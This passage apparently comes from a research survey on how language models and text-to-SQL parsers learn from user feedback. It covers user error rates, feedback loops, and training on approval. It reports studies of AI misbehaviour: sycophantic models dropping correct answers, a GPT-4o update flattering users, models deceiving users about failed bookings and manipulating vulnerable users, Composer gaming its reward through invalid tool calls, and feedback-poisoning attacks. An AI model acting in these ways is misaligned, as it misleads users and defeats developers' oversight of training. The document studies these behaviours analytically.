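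Suppose the human and the model each label 80% of the revisions as fixed. They would agree on 68% of cases by chance. A kappa of 0.81 would then mean they agree on 94% of cases, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean 76%. The gains on real criticism are therefore rough estimates. The judge's poor results there are too, because the same unreliable decisions determined which answer counted as fixed. The planted errors are much better evidence that the judge is biased.

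That bias can explain why the rewritten answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment won only 19% of comparisons when the reward model had not seen the criticism. It is harder to see how the bias explains the 48% they won when the reward model had seen it. But the 48% doesn't mean the criticism was useless. The model that used the criticism also had to read a weak model's answer and may have copied some of its faults, while the other model wrote a new answer without seeing the weak one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this problem by having both revisions start from the same answer, but they did not test whether a new answer would have been better than both.

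A biased judge does not easily explain the training results, because GPT-4 scored both benchmarks and the models trained with criticism did well on one and badly on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to apply to training too, but they did not train any models. They also left praise out of their data, so their work does not address the finding that users sometimes praise harmful answers.

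Both papers conclude that a model can usually follow a user's criticism. They differ on whether doing so improves its answers in general, which depends largely on how many complaints also apply to other users.

### One user's taste and everyone's error

A single message can contain both kinds of complaint, so for *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li and colleagues had a language model split each message into separate points and classify each one. A point is a general fix if a fully correct answer to the original request could not leave it out, and an optional refinement otherwise. Points that are too vague, contradict the request or ask for something new are unusable. Even the complaint about the film query might count as optional by this test, since the request named no column.

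They applied this to WildFB, a collection of real feedback selected from WildChat. Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the points as general fixes, 42.9% as optional refinements and 37.7% as unusable. Ministral3-14B gave almost the same shares. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' figure of 47.9% is higher partly because they asked a less strict question and counted whole pieces of feedback.

The method, SLIFT, uses general fixes to change the model's default behaviour through self-distillation, with only those fixes in the teacher's prompt instead of the whole message. It uses optional refinements to train a second component that looks at each new request and draft answer, then either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, trained on 15,000 pieces of feedback from WildFB.

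| Training | Following exact instructions (IFEval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 |
| Self-distillation on whole messages | 79.8 | 41.8 |
| General fixes and refinements both change the default | 82.9 | 44.6 |
| General fixes only | 84.4 | 47.0 |
| Full SLIFT | 86.4 | 47.7 |

The model improved when it learned only from the general fixes, but got worse when it learned from everything users wrote. IFEval uses a program to check answers, so an LLM judge's bias toward polished answers cannot explain the IFEval result. With Ministral, the full method again performed best, but mixing the refinements into the default behaviour did about as well as discarding them.

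Li and colleagues found a drop after training on whole messages, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues reported small gains for the same model and a similar method. The two groups used different data and training settings, and Li and colleagues tested the method as a competitor to their own. Li and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence for sorting feedback than against self-distillation.

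Feedback about taste is still useful to the person who gave it. *UPSHIFT* (2026) uses follow-up messages to learn what one particular user likes. It assumes that a user who intervenes is, on average, trying to get a better answer by their own standards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_u(Y_t) - R_u(Y_{t-1}) \mid \text{the message contains feedback}\right] > 0$$

Here R_u is user u's satisfaction, and Y_{t−1} and Y_t are the answers before and after the message. A single conversation can break this rule, because the model may misunderstand or the user may change their mind, so the method looks for a pattern across many conversations. If a user keeps asking for shorter answers, the model would shorten its answers only for that user.

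### Simulated feedback is much cleaner

The feedback on the planted errors was always accurate and about the error. Real feedback is much less reliable. Li and colleagues measured the difference by having a language model examine the first reaction to an answer in 834 simulated tasks and 13,866 real ones from WildFB. The model counted a reaction as fully usable if it was about the answer, indicated what was wrong, was specific and could be acted on.

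| Feedback | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| About the answer | 98.1% | 73.2% |
| About the answer and specific | 97.7% | 54.9% |
| Fully usable | 97.0% | 50.4% |

Differences in the kinds of task explain little of the gap between the two sets. After adjusting for them, the researchers found that 96.7% of the simulated feedback was fully usable, compared with 54.0% in the real logs. An ordinary company's logs could be worse, because WildFB had already been through a selection process. General fixes were only slightly more common in the simulated feedback, making up 23.6% of its points, compared with 19.4% in the real logs.

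The simulated feedback came from the procedure in *MemoryBench* (2025), a test of how well systems learn from feedback. In that benchmark's checks, annotators found it hard to tell simulated feedback from feedback written by people. A single simulated complaint can read as if a person wrote it, even though a set of thousands lacks the vague and irrelevant messages that real users send. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap in the range of behaviour.

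One visible difference is that 29% of people's messages in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service experiment were short, compared with 1% of those from a simulator based on GPT-4o. When the researchers gave a GPT-5-mini simulator instructions based on their findings, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give chatbots poor feedback, suggests that many users can't give much better feedback than they do. Participants often fell back on requests like "Improve the flow". One explained, "Sometimes I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". Some stopped giving feedback once the system had got basic things wrong more than twice, so the logs may contain little feedback on the conversations that went worst.

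## How often are users wrong, and what does a wrong correction cost?

Unlike a vague complaint, which gives a parser little to learn from, a mistaken one can train it to do the wrong thing. Users can approve a wrong query or object to a right one, and the damage depends on which mistake they make and how good the parser already is.

### Why users misjudge an answer

A wrong query often returns a result that looks right. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025), ten people who knew SQL each answered 12 BIRD questions using an interface built on GPT-4o. They could read and edit every query before submitting it, yet 65 of their 120 answers were wrong. Of these, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. For example, when asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the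 name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

Of the 89 answers that looked normal, 34 (38%) were wrong. Some participants may have doubted their answers, but in the recordings clear enough to analyse, positive remarks during a task did not reliably predict a right answer.

Carelessness seems to explain less of this than one might expect. Participants received the same fee regardless of accuracy, but their wrong answers took longer on average than their right ones (456 seconds compared with 374). Ipeirotis and Zheng infer that people mostly got stuck on those tasks rather than accepting answers too hastily. Some people do check more than others. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 16 people debug SQL and found that they trusted the language model but varied widely in how much of the work they left to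 it.

Users who don't know the answer may accept any result of the right type. In an example from Iyer and colleagues, a user who asks for papers from the 2016 ACL conference might accept a list of all ACL papers. Users can also correctly notice that a result is wrong but misjudge the cause. In the same paper's live test, users rejected correct queries mainly because the database was incomplete, which made a total look wrong.

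An explanation can also hide an error. In *Did You Mean...?*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) took 100 low-confidence programs that a parser had generated from requests to a digital assistant. A second model paraphrased each program in English, and three crowd workers judged whether the paraphrase matched the request. By majority vote, they approved 31 of the 33 correct programs, but also 37 of the 67 wrong ones. Slightly different programs often had paraphrases that meant the same thing, so a worker could correctly judge that a paraphrase matched the request and still approve the wrong program.

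Other users notice the error but describe the fix badly, as in nearly a fifth of the SPLASH remarks.

### How often users are wrong

In the last stage of Iyer and colleagues' live test, users rejected 6.1% of the correct queries and approved 6.3% of the wrong ones.

The second figure probably overstates how well users spot plausible errors. In that stage, 22.3% of all queries did not run, and rejecting those takes little judgment. About 36% of the queries were wrong, so only about 14% were wrong and also returned a result. If users rejected every query that failed to run, they missed about one in six of the wrong queries that returned a result (0.063 × 0.365 / 0.142 ≈ 16%).

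In Labutov and colleagues' data, about 4% of the feedback "corrected" a parse that was already right, and about 1% approved a wrong one. These are shares of all feedback, so they are not directly comparable with the rates above. When the right parse was longer, the number of needless corrections hardly changed, but workers missed more errors, and these complex queries are also the ones where a parser most needs help.

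Ratings of translations are much less reliable. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings from eBay customers for about 69,000 product titles translated from English into Spanish. Three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 of the titles, and their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). For example, customers gave a title about bean seeds one star, and the annotators gave it 4.66. The customers may have been rating the product, the picture or the sale. But the annotators also agreed poorly with each other (kappa 0.12), so the rating task itself was part of the problem.

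Training on these ratings did not significantly improve the translations. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a later review, cites the eBay logs as a case where noise may prevent learning completely. Customers' searches were more useful. When a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the words in the title that matched the search. Training on this signal improved the translations, probably because people looking for a product have a reason to choose their words carefully.

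Even attentive raters disagree about translations. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked students who were fluent in German and English to judge translated talks. Agreement between students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.23 when 16 students rated translations out of five and 0.24 when 14 others chose the better of two. When students judged the same item twice, they agreed with themselves only moderately (0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for choices).

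People should agree about queries more often than about translations, because a query has a more definite right answer, but they can agree and still be wrong. In Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme's test, the three workers were unanimous on 79% of the programs, yet the majority approved more than half of the wrong ones.

### What the errors do to training data

Suppose a system adds every query that users approve to its training set. Let p be the share of the parser's queries that are right, r the share of right queries that users reject, and f the share of wrong queries that they approve. The share of wrong examples among the approved ones is

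$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + p(1-r)}$$

At Iyer and colleagues' rates, users shown 100 queries from a parser that is right 25% of the time would approve 4.7 of the 75 wrong queries and 23.5 of the 25 right ones. This would add 28.2 examples to the training set, 17% of them wrong.

The table repeats the calculation for better parsers and for the much higher error rate in the paraphrase test. The last column shows how many of the rejected queries were right.

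| Parser's accuracy | Wrong among approved (live test) | Wrong among approved (paraphrase test) | Right among rejected (live test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16.8% | 63.8% | 2.1% |
| 63.5% | 3.7% | 25.3% | 10.2% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 36.9% |

Approvals are least safe to learn from when the parser is weak, because users have many wrong queries to approve by mistake, while complaints are least safe when the parser is strong. At 90% accuracy, more than a third of complaints are about correct queries, even though users reject only 6.1% of correct queries. In Iyer and colleagues' loop, a mistaken complaint means an expert labels one query unnecessarily. A system that acts on complaints directly can replace a correct query with a wrong one.

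The calculation assumes that f and r are the same for every parser, question and user, which is unlikely. A parser with 90% accuracy has probably stopped making obvious mistakes, and its users have less reason to check. The share of approved examples that are wrong would rise from 0.7% to 3.4% if users approved 30% of its wrong queries rather than 6.3%. The rates in the paraphrase test may overstate how often users are wrong, because the test included only programs the parser was unsure about.

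Users also make similar errors. If four people in ten approve a search for "Adam" that wrongly matches any name containing those letters, the training set contains a consistent wrong rule. A parser that learned it would also count Shirley Jackson among the authors named Jack. This is more harmful than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

### When the user objects to a right answer

A parser should accept users' corrections about what they meant, for example that they wanted names rather than addresses. But if the right count is 21 and the user insists it must be higher, the parser should check before changing anything.

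Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model giving up a right answer to agree with a user. The published tests use general questions instead of SQL, and their results vary widely. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It replayed each conversation with and without one line of pushback, to subtract the changes a model would have made anyway.

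On moral questions, where a change of answer is neither right nor wrong, Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers. GPT-5-mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. Mild questioning had the larger effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, at 22 points compared with 13 for the opposite opinion. A ranking of these models based on one kind of pushback might not hold for another.

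Six of the models also answered arithmetic questions, which do have right answers. Pushback led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to give up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated an opinion and 65 when the user questioned the answer. It usually redid the calculation. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Nine of the 11 models ran without visible reasoning, so they might behave differently when they can work through a problem first.

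*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found that the length allowed for a reply affects how often a model changes its answer when a user doubts it. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user always responded, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With at most 96 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B fixed 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43% and abandoned 14%. The models that Lee tested with long replies fixed 34–50% of their wrong answers and abandoned 4–20% of their right ones.

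If a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers the model fixes and k the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

Pushback therefore helps only if a is below c/(c + k), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies.

This rule assumes a user who challenges every answer, but real users complain more often when something is wrong. Suppose Qwen3-4B's rates applied to a parser with 90% accuracy. Challenging 100 answers at random would fix about 4 and break 12. If the complaints came from users like those in the live test, 63 in 100 would concern wrong answers, so 100 complaints would fix about 27 answers and break 5. The figures come from very different tasks, but they suggest that giving way sometimes can do more good than harm if users are reasonably selective.

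Models may be more likely to give way when a user gives a reason. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that rebuttals with citations caused the most changes from right to wrong, while simple rebuttals caused the most from wrong to right. A confident, specific correction to a correct query could therefore do more harm than "Are you sure?" Within a family of models, larger ones tend to give way less, according to *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025).

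Making a model less willing to change its answers is a poor solution. Lee altered the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, which had to answer without reasoning first, so that it never abandoned a right answer. The share of wrong answers it fixed fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy did not improve. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes the same objection to suppressing sycophancy in general. The aim should be selectivity, which *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measures as accepting correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. Among the seven assistants in that benchmark, willingness to change an answer did not by itself imply selectivity.

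A developer also can't tell from a model's concession whether the user was right. OLMo-2, one of the models in Lee's test, opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. A system that collects training data from its own logs should not count these concessions as evidence of a mistake.

### When the system keeps the mistake

If the model accepts a wrong correction but the system doesn't store it, only the user who made the correction gets a wrong answer, and only once. Storing the correction in memory can spread the mistake to other users.

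*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how a mistaken memory affects factual answers. Models were asked questions such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space, with and without a note that the user had learned at school that it is. With such notes, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, the largest drop among three models, and the share of answers that followed the misleading note rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. The belief was part of the model's input, as a stored correction would be, and no user was arguing for it.

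The effect could be larger in a text-to-SQL system, because its notes look like instructions. A user who wrongly corrects the query for authors named Adam might leave a note to search for names with a wildcard on both sides. The system would then retrieve that note for every similar question, and the resulting queries would run without an error message. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, a model could check misleading comments against the task's files, but a text-to-SQL system may have no source for checking a note about what a company means by "active customer".

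An administrator who finds a wrong correction saved as a note can delete it and check which answers it affected. The same mistake is harder to remove once the model has been trained on it, because the weights have no single entry to delete. The developers have to restore an earlier version of the model or train against the error, and they may not know which other answers it has changed. This is a reason to store new corrections outside the weights until someone has checked them.

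### What the remedies cost

Better explanations help some users find errors, though the evidence is mixed. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an experiment by Ning and colleagues in which three kinds of interactive help made people no faster or more accurate than editing the SQL directly did. But SQLucid users, who saw each part of an explanation linked to the query and the data, completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for users of two earlier systems. Explanations take time to read, and they only help if different queries have noticeably different explanations. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme let people choose between several paraphrases, the choices fixed five programs and broke four.

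More feedback options can distinguish users who are unsure from users who think a query is wrong. Iyer and colleagues offered five, including "Can't Tell" and "Incomplete Result", which was for a correct query on a database with missing data. Choosing "Can't Tell" keeps a user's guess out of the training set, but an expert then has to label the question. Users still confused the options. Most of the queries they wrongly rejected should have been marked "Incomplete Result".

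Agreement among several users is a powerful remedy if their errors are independent. With the live test's rates, a majority of three would approve a wrong query with probability

$$3f^2(1-f) + f^3 \approx 1.1\%$$

instead of 6.3%. For the parser with 25% accuracy, the share of wrong examples among the approved ones would fall from 17% to about 3%. This takes three times as many checks, and a company may rarely have three users who ask the same question and mean the same thing by it. It also does little about errors that most people share. The 37 wrong programs in the paraphrase test had already passed a majority vote.

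A system can instead learn how far to trust each user. If it knows a user's r and f, it can update the odds that a query is right after that user approves it:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-r}{f}$$

An approval from an average user multiplies the odds by 15 at the rates from the live test, but by only 1.7 at the rates from the paraphrase test, which makes it hardly worth recording.

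These rates are hard to estimate. If the system tested a user on 50 queries it knew to be wrong, a typical user in the live test would miss about three, which is too few for a precise estimate. The system would also have deliberately shown that user 50 wrong answers. Kreutzer and colleagues used a test that is easier to run, asking students to rate some translations twice. Keeping only the eight most consistent of the 16 raters increased agreement from 0.28 to 0.51, after adjusting for how generous each rater was. But this discarded half of the raters, and someone who is consistently wrong would still pass, such as a user who always searches for "Adam" in the wrong way.

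Checks against the database can catch some mistakes without taking up users' time. *SQLens* (2025) describes a set of automatic checks for generated SQL. On BIRD queries, its check for abnormal results flagged 40 errors with no false alarms. The check that found the most errors, which looks for unnecessary joins between tables, was right only 62% of the time. In one test, repairing queries whose filters matched nothing fixed eight and broke one. A system can run similar checks on a user's correction before storing it, much as Liu and colleagues' MIRA queries the database before reusing an old correction. These checks find queries that conflict with the data, but a count of 39 authors is not abnormal, so they would probably miss the Adam error.

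The system can also abstain when it is unsure. The table shows what happened to the 100 low-confidence programs in Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme's test under four policies.

| Policy | Right programs run | Wrong programs run |
|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 33 | 67 |
| Run only programs above a confidence threshold | 16 | 16 |
| Run the programs that users approve | 31 | 37 |
| Parse the approved paraphrase and run the result | 40 | 28 |

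The threshold stopped three quarters of the wrong programs but also half of the right ones. Asking users brought back nearly all the right programs, along with many wrong ones. The last policy did better on both counts than running the approved programs, perhaps because the paraphrases had no typing errors or unusual wording.

A system could apply the same threshold to learning, and store or train on an approval only if the parser was already fairly confident. This would keep out many wrong examples, but it would also discard approvals of unusual queries, from which the parser could learn the most. It would also miss mistakes made with high confidence. In Lee's test, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence, so a system that relied on the model's confidence in the revised answer could still keep the wrong one.

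## What happens when a system keeps learning from its users?

Most of the experiments so far measured one or a few rounds of learning. In a product that keeps learning, each update changes the answers users see, and their reactions to those answers become the data for the next update. A fixed training set has no such loop, so although some of its labels may be wrong, the parser's output cannot add more errors to it.

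In this loop, small errors of judgment can accumulate even if users are usually right. Take the earlier question about authors named Adam, where too loose a search returns 39 instead of 21. Suppose users approve the right query 90% of the time and the wrong one 95% of the time, because a higher count looks more complete. They approve queries that fail to run only 5% of the time. If each new parser produces these queries in the proportions in which users approved them from the last one, the share of query i after t rounds is

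$$s_i(t) = \frac{s_i(0)\,a_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j s_j(0)\,a_j^{\,t}}$$

where a_i is its approval rate. The starting shares in the table are invented, like the approval rates.

| Rounds of training | Right query | Wrong count | Fails to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 82% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 60 | 16% | 84% | 0% |

The parser improves at first because users reject the failed queries, so an experiment that stopped after two rounds would look successful. The parser then gets worse because users slightly prefer the wrong count.

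Data from outside the loop can prevent the decline. If annotators' labels make up a share v of each round's training data, the wrong count dies out as long as

$$(1-v)\cdot\frac{0.95}{0.90} < 1$$

which means that v must be above about 5%. With only 2%, the parser would end up right 38% of the time.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a related result for systems whose predictions influence the outcomes they later train on. In the simplest case, the predictions f change from one round to the next as follows:

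$$f_{t+1} = \alpha f^* + \beta f_t$$

f* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and β is the strength of the model's influence. Suppose a click depends 10% on an item's quality and 90% on how prominently the current model displays it, so β is 0.9. Each round of retraining then removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the predictions converge on quality. If β is 1 or more, the predictions converge only if training also penalises large predictions, and even then they are correct only up to a scaling factor.

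This is reassuring only if f* is worth learning. It includes any part of users' reactions that stays the same when the model changes, such as a lasting preference for high counts, and retraining on approval would converge on that part too. Hardt's main results also assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in each round, so they do not cover a model that forgets old skills as it learns new ones.

### A year of nightly training

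Sirisilp Kongsilp followed such a loop for up to a simulated year in *Learning through Discernment*. The study comprises 127 separate runs of two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each simulated day had four steps:

1. The model attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt.
2. A judge decides which attempts become lessons.
3. Overnight, training on these lessons changes an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, while the model itself stays fixed. The training replays the 150 most recent examples.
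4. On most mornings, the model takes a test on tasks it never trains on.

Most runs used the smaller model and WebShop, a simulated shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. The test score, out of 100, measures how well the purchases match. The model started at about 13. The table shows average scores for four kinds of judge and for a model without training.

| What decides which attempts become lessons | Day 7 | Day 14 |
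|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The model's opinion of its own work | 55 | 27 |
| The same, after hearing the user's words | 45 | 23 |
| The verdict the user meant to give, read without error | – | 42 |
| No training | – | 14 |

The models that judged their own work improved quickly and then lost most of what they had gained. All nine of these runs scored lower on day 14 than on day 7. In separate year-long runs, models that also received the user's words peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5. A run trained on true outcomes finished at 61. Kongsilp also tried three adapter designs meant to preserve earlier learning, but scores still fell.

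The "collapsed" models had lost a simple skill. They had mostly stopped buying anything. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of test tasks. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it did so in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests only about as well as before. The comparison is also imperfect, because only the self-judging models could retry tasks they thought they had failed and learn from the difference.

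The remaining judge was a separate small model that received the user's reaction but not the result. Kongsilp trained it beforehand on conversations about other things and froze it during the run, so changes in the main model could not affect its judgment. With users who reacted plainly to each purchase, four of five runs learned from at most seven lessons each and scored between 34 and 59 after two weeks.

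Kongsilp then introduced more realistic users, who sometimes gave up politely, along with a new version of the reader. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night. One shopper left without the loafers they had asked for but wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me". The reader gave the attempt the highest score, and the model then trained on an attempt in which it had bought nothing.

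A stricter reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as approval, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. This test overstates the reader's accuracy, because its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the shopper's message. After two weeks, four of the five runs using the stricter reader scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 scored by runs trained on true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up.

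By day 60, the four surviving runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. The cause is unknown. The surviving runs learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more in the runs trained on true outcomes, so their lessons may have been too scarce. But runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp proposes testing this explanation by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

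Across 97 two-week runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores. The Spearman correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. The correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence because every run started at about the same level. Of 20 runs with a frozen reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or below, while none of the other 13 did. No run had more than six lessons on its first night, so one failure could be most of the training data.

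### When customers cannot see the result

WebShop's users knew whether they had received the right product. In a second set of runs, the models worked as customer-service agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark whose customers see only the conversation, not the database where the agent changes bookings and orders. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, and the stricter reader judged how each conversation ended.

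Only 20% of the conversations the reader accepted had succeeded. It had read them correctly, because the customers really had thanked the agent for work it had done wrongly or not at all. Before any training, the reader accepted 6% of successful airline conversations and 30% of failed ones. In an idealised loop like the one above, training on the accepted conversations would cut the odds of success to a fifth of their previous value in a single round (0.06/0.30).

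After 30 days, the larger model's overall success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of those correct lessons came from airline tasks, where the model already did well. Its success on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. This suggests that correct lessons can narrow a model's skills if they cover the tasks unevenly, but the conclusion is tentative because each condition had only three runs and Kongsilp did not run an untrained model alongside them. The difference between the final rates of 4% and 13% is not statistically significant.

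All of these results come from one author, Kongsilp, who used very small models and simulated users, and designed some of those users. A larger model may judge its own work better. Repeated updates also do not always cause decay. In *SynAct* (2026), a procedure rewrote the rules in an agent's prompt over ten rounds with an expert's help, with little sign of accumulating damage. On one benchmark, the gain grew from 11.4 points after the first round to 20.6 after the sixth. Either the quality of the feedback or the unchanged model weights could explain the difference from Kongsilp's results.

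### Training for approval

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, three days after completing its release. The new version flattered users and was also prone to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains the model with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, made without a test that isolated the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is uncertain. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused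 too much on short-term feedback".

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users and measured, among other things, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model trained to earn those clicks should do well on such a test whether or not it has improved. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users' responses were positive.

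A controlled experiment at Meta gives a better idea of how rewarding approval affects a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama chat model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

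| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily optimised model said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, which is a serious weakness in any signal meant to improve a parser.

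Training for approval can also make a model treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and some users approved when it encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others sound advice. Background information in the prompt implied that the users it encouraged were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without that information.

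In another setting, a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the false reports stopped, but the first model learned to talk users out of booking. This setting is the closest to text-to-SQL, where most users cannot read the query. Since users readily reject queries that fail to run, a parser trained on their approval might learn to return a plausible table when it should report a problem.

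Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect these changes. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved scores on the tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and language models supplied all the feedback. The experiment therefore shows that such behaviour can arise, but not how often it would in a real product.

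In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings and tested 11 models with a different training method. Half of their simulated users were susceptible. Selective harm appeared again, but not in every model. Larger models did less harm in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more when giving general advice (0.81) or discussing politics (0.72). The protection in the therapy setting came from safety training, since two 7-billion-parameter models without it did about as badly as the smallest chat models.

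A developer could not have predicted these results from the models' initial answers or from most of the safety benchmarks. The feedback was again simulated, and because the largest model had 14 billion parameters, it is unclear whether the pattern holds for today's leading models.

Users can also deliberately abuse a system that keeps learning from them. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can lead a model to give false information to all its users.

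### New versions every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published two accounts of models that it updates from live use. One of them, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

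In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions would therefore have hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was that programmers had fewer bad suggestions to reject.

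Cursor's other account concerns Composer, the coding assistant that gets new weights every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that live training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The gains are modest, and neither account compares learning from users with training on an equal amount of labelled data.

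Composer also learned to exploit gaps in its reward. The training system discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The reward also depended partly on the edits the model made, so the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the number of edits would have kept falling if the developers had not noticed and changed the reward.

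Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in live use than in simulation, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. This is plausible for programmers, who can read and run the code, but less so for someone who receives a table from a query they can't read. Cursor can also see whether an edit stays in the code, which is a better signal than thanks or complaints because it depends on what the user does after the conversation.

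### Safeguards for continuing updates

Developers can catch many failures by testing each version on questions kept out of training, as Cursor does before releasing a new Composer. Kongsilp used daily tests only to measure the damage, but a rule that blocked any update after a sharp fall in the score would have stopped the three runs that collapsed on the first night. A slow decline is harder to catch. The four surviving runs with the stricter reader lost an average of 38 points over 46 days, or less than a point a day, so developers need to compare each version with the best earlier one as well as its immediate predecessor.

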